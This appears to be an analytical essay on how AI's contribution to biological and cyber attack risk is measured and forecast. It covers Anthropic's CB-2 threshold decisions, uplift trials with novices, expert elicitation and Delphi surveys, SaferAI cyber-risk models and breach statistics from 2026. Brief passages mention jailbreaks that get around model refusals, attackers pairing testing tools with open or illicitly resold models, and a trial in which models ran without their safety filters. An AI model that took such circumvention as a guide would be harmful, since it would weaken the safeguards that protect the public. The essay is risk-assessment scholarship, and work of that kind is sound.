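As a precaution, Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic training produce known weapons. Its most difficult judgements now concern a higher capability threshold, CB-2, which covers new weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and then about Mythos 5.2, which it released in November.

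The evidence for these decisions comes partly from experts grading plans, with no unaided team for comparison. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates worked with language-model specialists for 16 hours on a defensive task, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell plant-disease specialists' plans from other biologists' plans, which suggests that the model closed much of the gap in expertise. But every team had the model. The exercise relied on the participants' own opinions instead of a comparison group, and seven out of nine thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

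*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar results from the newest model's system card. In two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Participants and graders had seen only work done with the model, and nobody checked their judgements by giving another team 15 days without it. The graders rated no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so even if participants needed the model to produce their reports, the reports may not have been of much use. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

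The small number of judges is another weakness. Three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, so the average of 2 matches none of their ratings. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model was probably below the threshold. But it criticises the reliance on what may have been fewer than ten experts and the lack of any independent check of the evidence on chemical and biological risk.

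Mowshowitz also agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2, but asks what score would have led to a different one. In the 2025 trial, Anthropic at least had bars that an outsider could compare with the result. Without them, each new model can improve modestly on the last, and no single step looks large enough to matter. Mowshowitz doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Comparing decisions over time is even harder because the threshold has moved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a revised definition.

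The small number of judges, the 16-hour limit and the lack of a stated bar are better reasons to doubt these decisions than the missing comparison group. Any of the three could lead Anthropic to miss a model that had crossed the threshold, whereas the missing comparison group would tend to make the model look more dangerous than it is.

### How much a result should change a forecast

Suppose that in early 2024 a forecaster gives even odds that the previous summer's models had materially raised the risk of a biological attack. RAND then publishes its result. To update those odds, the forecaster needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the models added no risk divided by its probability if they did.

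The first step concerns only the plans. Suppose the models either had no effect on viability scores or raised them by half a point. RAND observed a fall of 0.22 points, with a standard error of 0.45. On a normal curve, the relative likelihood of a result z standard errors from its expected value is e^(−z²/2).

- If the models had no effect, z = 0.22/0.45 = 0.49, and the relative likelihood is 0.89.
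- If they added half a point, z = 0.72/0.45 = 1.6, and the relative likelihood is 0.28.

The result therefore favours "no effect on plans" by about three to one. It would be a mistake to apply that ratio directly to the risk of an attack, because plans and attacks are different things. A model might help in the laboratory without improving anyone's plan, or improve plans that would fail anyway. The forecaster might judge that there was a 60% chance of better plans if the models had raised the real risk, and a 20% chance if they had not. These two numbers are invented, but any forecaster who uses the study has to assume something like them. The likelihood of RAND's result is then

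no added risk: 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.77

added risk: 0.4 × 0.89 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.52

The likelihood ratio is 0.77/0.52, or about 1.5, so the forecaster's probability that the models had raised the risk should fall from 50% to about 41%. That is a small change, though bigger than five years without an attack would justify, and it applies only to the models of 2023. The same study should hardly change the forecast for a model released in 2026.

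Adding more teams would help only to a limited extent. Even if a very large exercise proved that a model had no effect on plans, the ratio would be only 0.8/0.4, or 2, and the forecast would fall to 33%. Proof that the model improved plans would give a ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, in the other direction, and the forecast would rise to 75%. These limits come from the assumed link between plans and attacks, so getting past them requires testing something closer to an attack than a written plan.

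## Asking experts how a test result would change the risk

The forecaster in the previous section had to invent two numbers to get from a result about written plans to a forecast about attacks. Researchers can ask specialists for such numbers instead. They describe a test result and ask the specialists how likely an attack would be if an AI system achieved it. The answer is a conditional forecast. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that no formula can yet replace this step because the path from a model's capabilities to harm is too complex to map directly. It notes that the nuclear industry relies on experts in a similar way.

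### Getting usable numbers from experts

Expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgements by a fixed procedure, so that the answers depend as little as possible on how the organisers asked or who spoke first. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. The organisers fix the wording of each question. Participants answer alone and give their reasons, then read one another's answers, usually without names, and often discuss them. They answer again in private, and the organisers combine the final answers.

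The question must specify in advance which events would count. Experts and superforecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

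A definition can also be so broad that the answers are hard to use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. According to MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy. Two experts who both answered 10% may have been thinking of different events.

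Righetti's reviewers saw someone else's numbers before giving their own. Having experts answer privately first prevents this. They exchange reasons afterwards, because one of them may know something that the others don't. With biological weapons, even exchanging reasons can be risky. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 asked for forecasts of catastrophic risk from pathogens without written reasons, because they feared that the discussion would produce dangerous information.

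How organisers combine the answers matters most when experts disagree by large factors. Suppose five experts put a yearly risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3% and the average is 1.3%. Someone who finds all five equally credible should use the average, for the same reason as with Righetti's simulation, even though one expert's 5% accounts for most of it. Surveys of this kind usually report the median.

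Medians can mislead when the question is conditional. Take three invented experts:

| | Yearly risk | Yearly risk if AI passes a test |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Expert C | 2% | 2% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The median rises fivefold, although two of the three experts think the test result makes no difference. To find out how much a typical respondent changed their mind, an analyst has to calculate each person's change first and then take the median of those changes.

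### The 2025 survey of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between December 2024 and February 2025. The survey asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first with no assumptions and then assuming that AI had reached one of 13 levels of capability by early 2026. The median answer was 0.3% with no assumptions and 1.5% assuming one of those levels.

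Of the 46 experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had doctorates. They came from leading laboratories, research institutes and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may be more worried about AI than other biologists are. The 22 generalists were superforecasters.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
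| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Safeguards therefore removed about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But the last row applies only if developers of the most capable models keep them closed, so that nobody can download and modify them, and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The major economies would also have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

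The experts' median risk estimates were higher if AI scored well on the test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. Neither assumption implies the other, and the gap is small enough to be noise. But real help in the laboratory seems much closer to an attack than a test score does, so respondents may have taken the score as a sign of broader ability.

The generalists' results were similar to the experts', even though experts and generalists had differed by a factor of up to 100 on some questions in the 2022 tournament. In the institute's June 2026 survey, the generalists were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, giving a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

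Similar medians can hide very different individual answers. The confidence intervals in the survey's charts show how much each median might change with a different sample of respondents, not how far the respondents disagreed. The institute asked 77 people a nearly identical question for its later survey about a laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues found that a quarter of them answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, a 200-fold gap.

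The survey is also not an independent check on Righetti's model, although their results look similar. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* lists Righetti as one of the survey's authors, and Righetti took several of the model's inputs from the survey.

To meet the survey's condition on the virology test, AI had to match the best of five teams of virologists. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The institute then tested current models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had met the condition by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also met a second condition, on long questions about biological threats. The median forecast for the virology test was at least five years too late. That doesn't show that the respondents were equally wrong about epidemics, which most of them knew far more about, but it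 does mean they had imagined the condition as distant.

### What passing the test would signal

The probability of an epidemic given that AI passes a test may not show how much passing it changes the risk. The same problem arose with the groups in an earlier section that chose to use AI. The survey asked people to imagine that AI matched the virologists in early 2026, years before they expected it to. If that happened, AI would probably be ahead of expectations in many other ways too.

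An invented forecaster shows how large this effect could be. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is advancing quickly. If it is, AI has a 90% chance of passing the test by the date in question, and the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.75%. If it is advancing slowly, AI has a 2% chance of passing, and the yearly risk is 0.15%. Before any result,

risk = 0.1 × 1.75% + 0.9 × 0.15% ≈ 0.3%

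The overall chance of a pass is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 10.8%, and most of that comes from the fast world. If AI passes, the chance that progress is fast therefore jumps from 10% to 83% (0.09/0.108), and

risk = 0.83 × 1.75% + 0.17 × 0.15% ≈ 1.5%

These are the survey's two medians, but passing the test doesn't change the risk in either world, because the forecaster only learns from the result which world they are in.

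The additional risk in the fast world may still be due to AI, so 1.5% could be a sensible answer for a government that wants to know how worried to be if AI passes the test. But in this example, withholding the model that passed would not prevent any risk, so 1.5% would be a poor answer for a company that wants to know how much risk it would prevent by doing so.

A forecaster who gave both medians, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed, could put the chance of a pass at 20% at most, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Once AI passed, a consistent forecaster should have moved to 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed the 77 people later in 2025, after AI had met the condition, their median was again 0.3%. They were mostly or entirely a different group, and some may not have heard about the test. The result may also have looked less alarming because it arrived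 without the other changes people had imagined alongside it. If so, conditional forecasts partly measure how people expect to react to news, which may differ from their actual reaction.

In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about two futures, one in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one in which it progresses rapidly. The median expert put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow future and 10% in the rapid one. Comparing two explicit futures is clearer than comparing one condition with a vague "no assumptions", and it suits a question about AI progress as a whole. But the institute says the comparison only partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress. Respondents can still imagine the two futures differing in other respects, such as wealth or relations between the major powers.

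### Adding expert judgement to incident data

Cybercrime has the data that biology lacks. An analyst can start from thousands of real attacks and ask experts only what AI would change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the research organisation SaferAI and published in December 2025, does this in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers settled on nine, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states.
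2. Build a model of each one, in which the expected yearly loss is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, using incident reports, case studies and a specialist's review.
4. Choose tests that indicate how capable an AI system is. The study used two sets of 40 hacking tasks, one drawn from competitions and the other from flaws in real software.
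5. Ask experts what each factor would be if AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, as Righetti did.

The fifth step takes the most work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, in which criminals lock small companies' data and demand a ransom. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates per person, although the researchers skipped factors that were already close to certain. For each estimate, experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence is meant to reduce the common tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. After a discussion led by superforecasters, everyone answered again.

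The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

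For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists. They compared its answers with the human experts' on the ransom scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% too low, the total loss would be about a thirty-seventh of the right figure (0.3³ = 0.027). The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times the model's.

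Nobody knows which set of answers is closer to the truth. The five imaginary specialists agreed with each other more than the real ones did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the same model produced all five. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about such methods, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved problem. It adds that human experts also disagree, so they too are an uncertain standard.

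In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still if AI could solve every task in both tests. The first increase was largest for email fraud by amateurs. No single factor explained most of the change across the nine scenarios.

The estimated loss fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransom attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which was at least plausible for the tools of 2025. But part of the fall was an artefact of the model replacing some of the wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the averages.

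The researchers call their results illustrative and warn against using the exact figures for decisions. They took their baseline from incident data but relied on judgement for the effect of AI, because no data connect a score on these tests to a change in the number or success of attacks. The method also needs a baseline above zero. For a new type of attack, the number of attackers and attempts would both start at zero, and no multiplier can raise them. The researchers describe choosing realistic values in that case as a different problem, and a deliberate epidemic is one example.

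### When incidents start to appear

In autumn 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks with AI tools since September. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used tools designed for testing an organisation's own defences to exploit simple weaknesses that had often existed for years. The rise coincided with the release of free tools of this type. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that attackers combined the tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The experts in the 2025 survey expected safeguards to work if models were closed, but at least for cyberattacks, that condition was not met.

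Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal data to a government commission within three to five days. *Double Trouble* gives 2,094 reports of breaches from cyberattacks between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year. The monthly figures come from Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
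|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

A first estimate of how many of the 830 reports were due to AI might assume that the earlier trend continued. The daily rate rose by a third in September, and another rise of a third would have produced about 215 reports in the first 16 days of October. The actual number was roughly 600 higher.

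But those 600 are an estimate of how unusual October was, and AI's effect could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports, and because news of breaches may prompt companies to look for their own. It could be larger because AI may already have caused the rise from July to September, in which case the trend doesn't show what would have happened without AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

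TRT Haber's *Financial Times*, a Turkish summary of that newspaper's reporting, cites a private institute that recorded 193 incidents in October, up 138% from September, a much smaller increase than the fivefold rise in the official daily rate. Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* reports a drop in a broader official count, which covers breaches of all kinds, from 21,007 to 19,417 in that fiscal year. Many of these breaches involved documents or credit cards sent to the wrong person, so the total is a poor measure of hacking.

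A comparison with another country is more informative. The Turkish summary also cites an analyst who found that Japan had about half as many reported incidents per person as the United States from January to September, but 43% more in October. Japan's rate nearly tripled relative to the American one. Attackers could use the same AI tools against both countries, so the tools alone don't explain the change. The cause may have been a campaign against Japanese companies or a difference in reporting. AI could also have removed a protection specific to Japan, such as the difficulty of its language for foreign criminals.

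British figures show how little a yearly total can reveal about AI's effect. CPO Magazine reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the year before. For the following year, ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives only 80, although total reports to the centre rose slightly, from 1,727 to 1,831. The fall is hard to reconcile with The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), which described a fairly steady rate that spring. At four a week, the count would reach 80 in 20 weeks, so the centre may have changed how it classifies incidents. Anyone who judged AI's effect from these counts would have found a large increase in the first year and a large decrease in the second, when AI was considerably better at hacking.

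Even knowing exactly which attackers used AI would not tell us how many breaches AI caused. Suppose investigators found AI tools in 400 of Japan's 830 cases. If the attackers would have broken into half of those companies anyway with older tools, AI caused only 200 breaches. When an attacker finds a weak password that has been there for years, AI may also have brought forward a breach that would have happened eventually. Some of the breaches in a sudden surge would then have happened in later months without AI, so October's count would overstate the long-term increase.

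Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing how breach rates changed after the free tools came out at companies whose weaknesses the tools can find and at similar companies whose weaknesses they can't. If breaches rose only in the first group, AI would be the likely reason. Researchers couldn't make such a comparison for an epidemic, because there would be only one event. Investigators who found a chatbot on the attacker's computer would still have to judge whether the attack would have failed without the chatbot.

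### Comparing old forecasts with events

In May 2025, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques instead of creating new ones, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. In British intelligence reports, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%.

The centre's description of autumn 2026 fits this forecast closely, including the absence of new techniques, which was the part more likely to be wrong. But the forecast didn't say how large the rise would be, so a 5% rise would have fitted as well as a fivefold one. The centre also predicted that AI would cause the rise, and a count of attacks can't show whether it did. And the centre judged its own forecast. In its latest annual report, the centre expects AI attacks on critical infrastructure by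 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. That forecast will also be hard to judge, because someone will have to decide how much AI must contribute for an attack to count as an "AI attack".

The SaferAI models are harder to compare with events, because they were not intended as forecasts and their scenarios don't exactly match the new attacks. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of change in any of the nine scenarios, partly because the language model predicted that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. That result looks doubtful, because the NCSC describes the new attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, which suggests that attackers are making many more attempts.

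The 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute will be much easier to score because it asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which the FBI publishes every year. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Median expert's forecast of reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly until 2030 | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If AI progresses rapidly | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

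These forecasts may be too low. Losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and had doubled by 2025, which is growth of about 27% a year. The forecast for rapid progress implies growth of only 22% a year until 2031, and the forecast for slow progress implies 14%. If losses kept growing at the recent rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, though the experts did give a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Once the FBI publishes its figure for 2026, we can check whether the forecasts started at the right level, but not whether the gap between the two rows was right, because only one of the two futures will happen.

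The survey US Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005 is the oldest expert survey on mass-casualty attacks with a forecast period that has ended. His office asked 85 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation how likely attacks were over the next ten years. On average, they gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world, about 33% for a major biological attack and about 40% for a radiological attack, such as a bomb that spreads radioactive material. None of these had happened by 2015.

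This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. If the three averages were right and the events independent, the chance that none would happen was 0.71 × 0.67 × 0.60, or about 29%. A decade with no attacks was therefore only about 3.5 times as likely under forecasts close to zero as under these averages. The events were not really independent, because a single well-organised terrorist group could have raised all three risks together. That makes the absence of attacks even less surprising.

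The biological forecast alone is about 4% a year, more than ten times the 0.3% that experts gave for a human-caused epidemic in 2025. The two questions differ, since an attack can be "major" without killing 100,000 people. But even if both figures were for the same question, ten years without an attack would favour the lower one by only about 1.5 to one.

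## A laboratory trial that forecasters predicted in advance

Most forecasts about AI and attacks are hard to score, either because the event has not happened or because nobody can tell how much AI contributed to it. Forecasts about the laboratory trial of 153 novices are an exception. Seventy-seven people predicted the trial's results without having seen them, and also estimated the risk of a major outbreak. Three months later, most of them learned the results and estimated the risk again. We can therefore compare their predictions with the results and see whether they changed their risk estimates after learning they had been wrong.

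### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site, a non-profit research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the participants as mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

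The organisers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 people could use only the internet, and the organisers blocked chatbots on their computers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

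The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The laboratory was fully equipped, but nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use. The scientists who tested the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

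The researchers preregistered their main measure, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Anyone who dropped out counted as a failure.

### What nine successes can rule out

The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

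The result is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Nine people succeeded, four of them from the AI group. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the AI group is 25%. If AI doubled the success rate, each had a two-thirds chance of coming from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four is 10%. The result is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the success rate, but about 30 times as likely as if AI increased the rate fivefold.

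The trial was less sensitive than the researchers had expected because far fewer participants succeeded. They had chosen its size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised it to about 17%. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

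### Signs of help on smaller steps

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |

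The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rate on that task was 80% in the AI group and 63% in the other group, with a p-value of 0.025. That would usually count as significant, but the researchers tested four tasks in two ways, so one such result could easily be chance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

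Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted one step after another, so a group that got ahead early would tend to stay ahead.

To get more information from the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They decided to do this only after seeing how few people had succeeded.

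| Estimate | Success with AI ÷ success without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from the model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The second estimate is above 1, unlike the first, because the model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so gains on the other tasks raise the estimate for the core sequence. That assumption is reasonable, but the trial could not test it well. The upper limit of 2.62 appears twice by coincidence. Hong and colleagues conclude that effects above about 2.6-fold are unlikely, but this comes from the last row and concerns a single typical task.

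The separate rates also provide a rare check on step-by-step risk models. An analyst who treated the core tasks as independent would multiply the internet group's success rates (55% × 18% × 12%) and predict that 1.2% of the group would complete all three. The actual figure was 6.6%, more than five times as high. The tasks were linked because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, and those who managed one task were presumably more capable than average.

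### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem, because its task turned out to be too easy. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology attempted a three-day task using harmless bacteria (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

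Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had finished. A final test confirmed the product for three with AI and two without. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

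Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that almost nobody should be able to complete a good test without AI, because otherwise AI has little room to help. Active Site's trial shows the risk of taking that advice too far. If nearly everyone in both groups fails a task, the results reveal little about the difference between the groups.

They also argue that such studies should focus on how people use AI rather than on statistical significance. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Observations like this can explain why AI fails to help, but they don't show how much it changes the success rate, which a risk model needs.

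### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of Active Site's trial. Parry and colleagues report these medians for the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
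| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The overall forecast was much worse for the novices in the AI group than for those in the internet group. If the internet group's true success rate had been the forecast 12%, a trial of this size would still have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time, so that forecast may have been close to right. If the AI group's true rate had been the forecast 27%, four or fewer successes would have occurred about once in a million trials. Even if the true rate had been the 16% that superforecasters predicted, four or fewer would have occurred only about 0.4% of the time.

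The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, but they implied the smallest relative uplift. The ratio of their median forecasts, 40% to 30%, was 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample. The virologists erred mainly by overestimating beginners, perhaps because the techniques are routine for virologists.

The evidence that good forecasters beat specialists is thin. Only 17 virologists took part, and the difference between them and everyone else had a p-value of 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the internet group. For superforecasters against all the experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. Parry and colleagues also repeatedly drew new random samples from their respondents. The superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in just over 75% of these samples, so there is a fair chance that a new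 survey would give a different order.

This evidence also comes from a single experiment, in which success rates were low. Anyone who tends to give low estimates would have done well, whether or not they understood the problem. Surprisingly high success rates would have favoured the virologists.

### How they revised the risk

The respondents had also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

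The median change was zero, despite the apparent cut of a third, because 30 of the 65 respondents did not change their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not have caused every change. Their estimates moved closer together, which could reflect the new evidence or a wish not to stand out.

Leaving the estimate unchanged was defensible, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and the question was about 2028. Someone who thought that most of the risk came from accidents, governments or trained specialists also had little reason to revise their estimate because of a result about novices.

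The institute then asked what respondents would think if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a higher success rate with AI. In the main example, 5% of the internet group would still succeed.

| Success with AI in a 2026 repeat | Median risk of a major outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift could only roughly double the risk if 0.2% of the 0.3% is fixed and has nothing to do with novices, while the other 0.1% rises in proportion to their success. With a fivefold uplift, the total is then 0.2% + 5 × 0.1%, or 0.7%. With a tenfold uplift it is 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that respondents gave.

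Righetti's step model behaves similarly. If AI raised science graduates' laboratory success fivefold and changed nothing else, the yearly risk in the hand calculation would rise only from 0.17% to 0.33%, because specialists account for most of the baseline risk. Righetti is also a senior author of the trial, so this is not independent confirmation.

Estimating the risk of an outbreak from the trial's results takes at least two steps. The first is judging whether success in the trial indicates an ability to make an influenza virus, given several months. Most respondents thought the two were closely related. After the trial, they lowered their estimates of that ability much more than their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. The second step is judging whether anyone with the ability would attempt an attack, succeed in releasing the virus and start an epidemic, and the trial provides no evidence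 about any of these.

### Do the revisions fit together?

In the first survey, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%. In the hypothetical example, a 25% success rate corresponded to a risk of 0.7%. If the second pairing is right, people who expected 27% should have started at about 0.7% rather than 0.3%, and learning that the actual rate was 5% should have more than halved their estimate, a much larger change than they made.

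The two pairings can be reconciled, because a rise from 5% in 2025 to 25% in 2026 would mean that AI was improving quickly, which is a reason to worry about 2028 beyond the 25% itself. A forecaster who had expected 27% from the start would not have had that additional reason to worry.

The less flattering explanation is that people react more strongly to a result they imagine than to one that occurs. Something similar seems to have happened when AI passed the virology test from the institute's 2025 survey. Two cases with mostly small changes are weak evidence, but they are a reason to be careful with conditional forecasts.

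A smaller mismatch is that the new median, 0.2%, is below the medians for all three imagined results (0.3%, 0.7% and 1.3%), so no weighted average of them can produce it. This doesn't prove that any individual forecaster was inconsistent, because these are medians and rounding matters with numbers this small.

### Why the models' knowledge did not reach the bench

Novices with AI do much better when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested them on several sets of biology questions and coding problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate because it reports a ratio of odds.

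Even on a computer, novices don't make full use of the models' ability. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the virology troubleshooting test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves. Part of that gap exists because the latest models are newer, but part presumably comes from novices asking the wrong question or rejecting a correct answer.

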